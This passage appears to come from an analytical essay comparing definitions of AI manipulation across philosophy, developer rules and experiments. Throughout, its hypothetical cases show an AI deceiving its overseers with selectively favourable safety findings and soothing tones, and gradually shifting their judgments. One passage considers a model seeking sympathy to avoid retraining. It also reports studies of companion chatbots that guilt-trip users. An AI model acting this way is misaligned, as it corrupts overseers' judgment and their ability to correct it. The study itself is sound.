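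This criterion doesn't require an intention to lead anyone astray, so it suits software that tests variations and keeps whatever works. Suppose a program tests progress bars and keeps the one that makes people work longest. We can call the program manipulative without deciding whether the overseer ought to rest. The criterion also handles Werner's hardest case well, since Egon reveals reasons to the woman in his moment of honesty, whatever he thinks her mind is for.

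It is easier to criticise a program that ignores reasons than to build one that reveals them. Klenk says that revealing reasons means making someone more likely to act, think or feel as her reasons support, because she recognises those reasons. For beliefs, the reasons are mostly evidence, so the AI should report findings that represent all eleven fairly. For desires, it would need to know what counts as a reason to want something, which Hume and Parfit disagreed about. In the overseer's case, someone has to decide whether the satisfaction of finishing is a reason to keep working or merely a feeling that gets in the way of her reasons.

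Klenk's example for emotion is a digital health assistant that tells a user she should be ashamed of the meal she ordered. He thinks a display of emotion can reveal reasons, just as an argument can. But the remark can reveal a reason for shame only if there is one. Some people think an unhealthy meal is nothing to be ashamed of, and others think shame is hardly ever fitting.

Klenk acknowledges that the ideal state to which manipulators are indifferent still needs specifying. He suggests comparing what an AI produced with what it would have produced if it had been trying to reveal reasons. We could make that comparison for the eleven findings. For the meal, we would first have to settle whether the user has anything to be ashamed of. His criterion therefore tells us something that ideals alone don't, which is whether the influencer cared about reasons at all, but an AI that had to satisfy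 it would need much the same ideals as before. (There is also a risk, which he mentions, that the criterion makes all generative AI manipulative, since a system that just predicts text may have no aim of revealing anything.)

### No stake in what people want

Byrnes thinks our ordinary concept of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will, not Ahmed's. But Ahmed's will always has causes, whether or not Bob is among them, and an AI that understood those causes well would find no natural place to stop tracing. One reader answered that we can describe the case without free will. Bob tells falsehoods or partial truths, and Ahmed predictably forms false beliefs and acts on them to Bob's advantage. That seems right about deception, but it relies on an ideal for belief and doesn't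 cover an assistant that changes what Ahmed wants.

Byrnes then considered several substitutes. One was to count someone as an agent if we can predict where she will end up better than how she will get there, and have the AI protect her agency. But a person brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible could still count as an agent, because she could find clever ways of making them that no one predicted. Another was to limit the AI's overall effect on the world, but good advice can have as large an effect as manipulation. He saw more promise in an AI that gives people relevant information without aiming for them to end up wanting any particular thing.

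Developers have some idea how to build this. Carroll and colleagues say an AI has an incentive to change something about a person if changing it is a way to earn more reward. Designers might hide that incentive from the AI by having it choose actions with a deliberately inaccurate model, in which its messages don't affect, say, the person's preferences. The assistant would then have no reason to use the progress bar to strengthen the overseer's urge to finish. But it might still show the bar for another reason, or because it had learned the habit by imitating people, and the bar would have the same effect on her.

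The rule gives poor results for the eleven findings if the AI also has no aims for her beliefs, since it might then report any three. This is partly why Byrnes rejected the rule. The earlier comparison with a maths teacher suggests letting the AI aim at accurate beliefs but not at any particular desires or emotions. But applying an ideal to beliefs alone works only if they are easier to judge than desires and emotions and can be handled separately from them, so this rule can't make the asymmetry claim matter less.

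Byrnes doubts that beliefs and desires can be handled separately, because he thinks they are entangled. To understand a long account of the skipped checks, an overseer has to want to keep reading, and she will read more carefully if she is worried. So an AI that aims only for her to understand has a reason to make her curious and worried. We could forbid the AI to worry her more than the fault warrants, but that rule is an ideal for emotion. Carroll and colleagues also note that a person's preferences are hard to separate cleanly from her beliefs.

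Another reader pointed out that a conspiracy theorist can be just as eager as Byrnes's ideal explainer to clear up people's confusions. Neither has to be hiding anything, and the difference between them is whether the things they explain are true.

### Compared with doing nothing

Harms's stopgap doesn't require deciding which values are good, since it only compares a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. When it is limited to final desires, as in his reply to Byrnes, it rules out the progress bar only if the overseer comes to want to finish reviews for their own sake. The three favourable findings and the soothing tone may not change her final desires, in which case this rule alone would permit both. The AI would therefore still need some standard for her beliefs and emotions.

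The rule also treats whatever happens without the AI as acceptable. Suppose the overseer's concern for the public stands at 10, and her employer's propaganda would reduce it to 6 over the coming year. An AI that helped her see through the propaganda would keep her at 10, and the rule would penalise it for the difference of 4. When a critic raised this sort of problem, Harms agreed and said it was worse. If the overseer protected herself with a tool the AI had built, the AI might manipulate her on her employer's behalf, to bring her down to 6.

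His repair is to compare over a very short time. He imagines an AI that has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance each minute of freezing and doing nothing for the rest of that minute. We then compare the person's values with what they would be if the AI had just frozen. Propaganda does little in a minute, so the baseline is close to what she values now, and the AI may help her resist. This solves the problem of outside influence, but it makes slow changes harder to catch. If the AI could ignore any difference of up to 0.001 each minute, it could move her by almost half a point in an eight-hour day.

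The critic also asked how people who don't understand human values could stop an AI from manipulating them. Harms conceded that his AI would need at least a rough understanding of people's values to avoid disturbing them. He still sees an advantage, because the AI could learn this itself and developers wouldn't have to supply it in advance. That seems fair, but the AI has to know people's values either way.

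Someone else suggested that each instruction should permit an ordinary amount of influence, so that "teach me about philosophy" would allow about as much change as a typical lesson. Harms liked the idea but worried that the AI might use that influence in a deal with a propagandist. The rule would also permit the progress bar if most software has one.

### What people would endorse

The most precise of these tests is based on outcomes, but its standard comes from the person herself. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. Conditions are semi-ideal if she has been shown all the relevant information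 available to humanity and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is. As in Railton's theory of a person's good, her better-informed self judges what would be appropriate for her in her actual situation.

Tarsney avoids objective standards because he doesn't want AI to be paternalistic. An AI that aimed to give people rationally justified beliefs might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects, so that people would correctly conclude that vaccines are generally safe. One that aimed to do what is good for people might exaggerate the benefits of exercise. He also drops the requirement that manipulation be covert, since advertisements can manipulate people who know what advertisers are doing.

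The overseer starts with a credence of 0.5 and would reach 0.67 by reading all eleven findings. If the AI reports three favourable findings, she ends at 0.89, which is 0.22 away from 0.67, whereas she started 0.17 away, so the report is deceptive under the test. If the AI reported just two favourable findings, she would end at 0.80, only 0.13 away, and the report would pass even though the AI chose both findings to reassure her.

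The progress bar is manipulative if the overseer, given all the facts and time to think, would judge that continuing was worse for her than stopping. Because she does the judging, we don't have to choose between Hume, Frankfurt and Parfit. But Tarsney gives no definition for emotions. The soothing tone counts against the AI only if it changes what the overseer believes or does. If it leaves her too calm but she orders the same repairs, the test doesn't count that as a loss. We could also test whether she would endorse her emotions, but a bored overseer might endorse her indifference even after learning everything about the danger.

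Semi-ideal conditions don't include reasoning well. If someone would still believe a conspiracy theory after seeing all the evidence, a true statement that talked her out of it would be deceptive by this test. Tarsney might accept this because he fears paternalism, but it is a serious drawback when other people's safety depends on an overseer's beliefs. The test also depends on values because it refers to "relevant" facts, and which facts are relevant to her choice depends on what she cares about.

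Although the test treats belief and choice alike, it is probably easier to use for beliefs. Tarsney describes measuring what people believe or choose before they hear from an AI, afterwards, and under conditions as close to semi-ideal as we can arrange. He thinks this would take thousands of hours for each model, and suggests training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add context. For a question such as whether a system passed its tests, a few careful readers could stand in for most people, because they would usually reach the same answer. One overseer's considered view about whether to work late would be a much poorer guide to another's.

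The test judges outcomes, so it doesn't catch the AI that discredits its rival with sound evidence. The overseer would endorse her decision on reflection. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions like Tarsney's fail to capture strategic deception and include simpler, less dangerous cases. On Berger's definition, an AI strategically deceives someone if it causes her to believe something false, has a belief-like state that the thing is false, and acts as it does because it wants her to believe it and expects its behaviour to bring this about. This definition doesn't catch the AI that discredits its rival either, because the overseer believes nothing false about the rival. It also misses the case of the three favourable findings if the AI thinks the system is probably safe. An overseer has reason to care about both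 definitions, since Tarsney's measures the damage to her judgment and Berger's identifies systems that may find new ways to damage it again.

### Leaving it to human judgment

If no definition works, we could train an AI on people's overall verdicts about which influences are acceptable. One of Byrnes's readers thought this should give decent results, because people can make the judgment call needed to draw the line. On this view, people might not get the best possible future, but they could get one they like. Byrnes regards this as giving up on a definition. He observes that people tend to call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" depending on whether they approve of it.

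Raters could easily tell that a report of three favourable findings was slanted if they saw all eleven findings, but not if they saw only the report. Raters would probably disagree about the progress bar, and they might prefer the soothing tone because it is pleasant to read. Klenk says that people have a questionable record of detecting manipulation and that their judgments about it sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' accounts.

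Byrnes mainly worries that an AI with goals of its own could gradually change the judgments meant to restrain it. He notes that people should ideally judge an influence beforehand, because someone who has been brainwashed will be glad of it afterward. But people's general standards can shift too. Klenk imagines a system that gets its users to accept covert influence, and even efforts to make them err, as legitimate persuasion. He thinks designers shouldn't respond by simply revising their theory of manipulation to match. If he is right, the users' new verdicts can be mistaken, so there must be some standard for manipulation besides whatever people currently approve of.

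Developers could make it harder for the AI to shift the standard by using a panel that the AI never talks to, or by recording people's judgments before anyone uses the system. The panel would be slow to learn from new cases, though, and it would still need different knowledge for different kinds of influence. It could judge the report on the eleven findings just once, and that judgment would apply to every overseer who wanted to know whether the system was safe. But to judge the progress bar, it would have to find out whether this particular overseer thought she should stop.

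## How do developers' rules and experiments treat belief, desire and emotion?

Developers already have to tell their models what counts as manipulation, even though philosophers haven't agreed on a definition. If the asymmetry claim is right, we would expect developers' rules about belief to be more specific than their rules about desire and emotion, and researchers to find false claims easier to count than excessive fears or unwelcome desires.

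### What the rules ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training them. The current version, published in January 2026, has quite detailed rules about belief. Claude should assert only what it believes, convey no more or less confidence than it has, and never mislead people with technically true statements or selective emphasis. It shouldn't even tell white lies, such as saying it loves a gift it dislikes.

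We could apply most of these rules to a sentence without knowing much about its reader, but there are two exceptions. The first is the rule that Claude should volunteer information if it reasonably concludes that a user would want it, which raises the problem of relevance again. The second is the rule against deception, which Anthropic defines as trying to create false beliefs that someone hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. This rule depends on what people would accept. For example, someone who asks Claude to bluff in a card game has consented to false beliefs about its hand. But we can safely assume that an overseer reading a safety report doesn't want to be fooled.

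Anthropic lets Claude appeal to emotions or self-interest "in ways that are accurate and relevant". An accurate appeal to emotion presumably arouses a fitting emotion, and "relevant" would rule out reminding Jill of the layoffs during an argument about the holidays. But neither word specifies how much alarm is too much. The rule about self-interest is clearer, because Claude may not use someone's interests to convince her that something is true, for example by offering her a bribe.

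Anthropic's definition of manipulation covers influence on "beliefs or actions" by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. It doesn't mention desires, which Anthropic addresses in its guidance on helpfulness. There it asks Claude not to encourage reliance on itself that isn't in a person's genuine interest, though reliance is acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her programming may not endorse relying on Claude to write her code. This test is close to Railton's idea of asking what a person's informed self would want for her. To apply it, Claude has to estimate what she would endorse on reflection, which is harder than checking whether a statement is true.

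An example in the constitution shows how far the facts can settle a case that also involves emotion. A man whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether he could have done something differently. Claude might point out that hindsight gives a clarity he didn't have at the time and that his grief reflects how much he cared, instead of claiming that he could have done nothing. Both points may be true, and both would probably make him feel less guilty. But if he ignored the symptoms for a month to save money, they might relieve him of guilt he ought to feel. A vet could tell us whether the illness was treatable, but not how guilty he ought to feel.

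Anthropic offers a warning sign for doubtful cases. Claude should suspect manipulation if it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, or if it expects the person to be upset on finding out. This applies to belief, desire and emotion alike, and doesn't require any ideals. The first condition has the same weakness as Noggle's 1996 standard, since an AI in Egon's position would be comfortable disclosing its influence. The second would flag the progress bar if the tired overseer would resent its purpose, but not if the assistant had already made her proud of never stopping. Anthropic doesn't present this as a definition, and admits that telling manipulation from respectful influence "can get ethically complicated".

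The same difficulty arises when Claude tries to influence its overseers. It may strongly disagree with a correction, but it may influence them only through "legitimate means". Lying to them obviously breaks this rule. It is less clear whether a model facing retraining may try to arouse their sympathy if everything it tells them is true. By Anthropic's test, the appeal would have to be accurate, which seems to depend on whether the model deserves sympathy. Anthropic calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain", so nobody can currently say whether the appeal would meet that test.

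Companies that build products on Claude can change some of these standards. They can turn off its default of giving balanced perspectives, for instance in a debate-practice app, and they can have it play a romantic partner or friend "within the bounds of honesty". They can't have it give users false information that could deceive them, or claim to be human when someone sincerely asks. So Anthropic lets these companies adjust which truths Claude selects and how warmly it behaves, but gives them much less freedom over whether what it says is true. There is a good reason for this, since a student practising debate knows that she is getting one side. But a companion can make a user feel guilty for leaving without saying anything false, and then only the vaguer rule about the user's genuine interest offers protection.

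OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is structured similarly, with some fixed rules and some defaults that users or developers can override. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier edition, OpenAI said its models should avoid steering users with an agenda and should default to objectivity. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it commits not to compromise that objectivity through system messages (instructions a model receives before the conversation starts) and to optimise for users' benefit, not revenue. Objectivity is mainly a standard for belief. The rule against having an agenda resembles Byrnes's idea of an AI with no stake in what people end up wanting. "Benefit" is harder to apply, because people who accept different ideals for desire will disagree about whether an evening of extra work benefited the overseer.

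A recent change to Anthropic's rules for its customers also focuses more on deception. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, the company has dropped its blanket ban on personalised targeting of voters because the ban covered harmless work, such as preparing voter information in several languages. The new policy, which takes effect on 12 November 2026, still forbids deceptive targeting and spreading false information about elections. It seems less clear how the policy would treat a campaign that sent each voter true stories about what she already feared most.

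Researchers at Google have discussed emotion more directly, though in general terms. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, argue that people's relationships with AI assistants should preserve their autonomy and not rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement". We would still need a standard for which entanglements are warranted. They think the principles for assistants should come from fair deliberation across society, which addresses who should set that standard. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. But a model that convinced a million people of an important truth would also change their beliefs substantially, so telling the two cases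 apart depends on the judgment about harm.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, also relies on harm. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The system must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading her to one she wouldn't otherwise have made. The European Commission's guidelines allow persuasion that appeals to emotion as well as reason if it is open about its aims and gives accurate information. The word "informed" fits belief best. The overseer with the progress bar has all the information she needs, so a lawyer would have to argue that her urge to finish had impaired her ability to use it.

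Developers and lawmakers therefore seem to find it easier to define honest information than a proper fear or a healthy desire. This is only modest evidence for the asymmetry claim. Societies have had laws against fraud for centuries, so companies may write more about honesty only because they have more existing rules to copy.

### What experimenters measure

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people to find out what makes chatbots persuasive. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, and used a language model to help rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the chatbots made. Training a model to be persuasive increased its persuasive effect by up to 51 percent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. When these methods made models more persuasive, they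 also tended to make them less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues could score the claims against a standard, but they could only measure how far people's opinions moved. Suppose a chatbot raises someone's support for a fuel tax from 40 to 50 on a 100-point scale. A fact-checker can check the chatbot's emissions figures, but not whether 50 is the right level of support, because that depends partly on how much that person and others value cleaner air.

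The accuracy scores also rate the chatbots' claims, not the beliefs people formed from them. An AI that reported only the three favourable findings about a system's safety would get a perfect score. The accuracy of claims is therefore both the easiest part of the standard for belief to measure and the easiest for a selective speaker to satisfy.

De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when people say goodbye to companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. In more than a third of the 1,200 farewells they analysed, the app replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly through curiosity and anger, not enjoyment.

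The researchers decided which replies counted as manipulative, and most of us would probably agree with them. But these cases are unusually easy because they involve false beliefs. If a chatbot doesn't suffer when people log off, a user who feels guilty for abandoning it has been misled about the facts, much as Othello was. A user is also misled if the chatbot hints at a secret it doesn't have. Cases are harder to judge when the user has the facts right and the only question is how strong the feeling should be. Counting tactics doesn't show whether people agree about those cases.

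In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can resist emotional tactics when software points them out. They asked 488 participants to seek advice from a chatbot that secretly pursued a harmful objective. Some participants also used DISARM, an interface that named the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies and explained what hidden aim they might serve. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the chatbot's objective than those of participants without DISARM.

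This result is encouraging and slightly surprising, since guilt trips often work on people who notice them, so disclosure might have done little. In an earlier pilot with 12 people, one participant described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The labels may have helped by giving people who had a vague suspicion something they could argue with. But Smith and colleagues also cite research in which disclosure backfired, for instance by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

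The chatbot's tactics were emotional, but Smith and colleagues measured their effect on participants' beliefs. They didn't have to decide how much sympathy or fear the participants should have felt. Because they had given the chatbot a harmful aim, they could treat any movement towards it as bad. We couldn't use the same measure for a doctor who frightens a heavy smoker with true facts, because we would want the smoker's beliefs to change and would have to decide how much.

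The experiment also doesn't show whether the labels improved people's judgment or just made them suspicious. Both groups talked to a manipulative chatbot, so we can't tell whether participants with DISARM would have resisted good advice just as firmly. Participants who saw the labels rated the chatbot as less reliable and less ethical, which was correct in this case. Smith and colleagues caution that poorly calibrated warnings can make people too sceptical of AI in general.

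Smith and colleagues mention a difference between misinformation and manipulation that supports the asymmetry claim better than their numbers do. A warning about misinformation can include a correction, such as accurate figures or a reliable source, but there is no established equivalent for manipulation. For example, a correction can give someone the true failure rate of 8 percent in place of a false 2 percent, while a warning that a chatbot has been playing on her sympathy still leaves her to work out how much sympathy to feel.

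### Would raters agree?

Carroll and colleagues concluded in 2023 that there was no consensus definition of AI manipulation and no reliable tool for measuring it. They sorted existing definitions by four features: whether a system gains from influencing people, whether it intends to influence them, whether people fail to notice, and whether the influence harms them. Raters who emphasise different features could disagree about a message even if they judged its emotional effect the same way. Measuring how often people agree about the same messages would therefore be an imperfect test of the asymmetry claim.

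One solution is to give raters a written rule. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models from six developers, in which language models judged responses to 2,360 prompts based on the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84 percent of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent, but scored lower on some important rules, including the one about avoiding political manipulation. Developers have since replaced both models several times, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. They are also hard to use as evidence about standards, because a low score could mean that a model often broke a rule or that the judges read it more strictly than its writers intended.

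None of these studies compares how well human raters agree about accuracy with how well they agree about emotional manipulation in the same messages. Such a comparison would need to account for chance agreement. Suppose two raters check 100 messages for falsehoods, each calls 10 of them false, and they agree about 90 of the 100. If each had picked 10 messages at random, they would still be expected to agree about 82, because both would call most messages true. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

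Suppose the same raters look for emotional manipulation, and each finds it in half of the messages. They agree on 76 messages, but chance alone would give 50, so kappa is (0.76 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.52. The raters agree more often about truth, but their agreement about manipulation is higher once we correct for chance. A researcher who reported only percentages would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who reported only kappa.

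What raters are asked to decide also matters. Two people could agree that "I'll be so lonely without you" appeals to guilt but disagree about whether the guilt is excessive. High agreement that the message appeals to guilt would show that people can recognise a tactic, which is compatible with the asymmetry claim. To test the claim, researchers would have to ask whether the emotion is excessive, and include messages in which the facts are right but the proper strength of the emotion is open to dispute. They should also include slanted selections of true statements in the tests of belief.

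Even good agreement among such raters might not carry over to overseers. Most participants in these experiments are members of the public who talk briefly with a chatbot about a subject outside their work. Participants in the DISARM pilot chose from topics they were fairly uncertain about. An overseer has expertise, colleagues and access to records, so she may be much harder to mislead about a test result. But she may also work with the same system every day for months, and Smith and colleagues cite evidence that small manipulative cues can build up over repeated exchanges. We can't learn from a single-conversation experiment how she would feel about the system after months of use.
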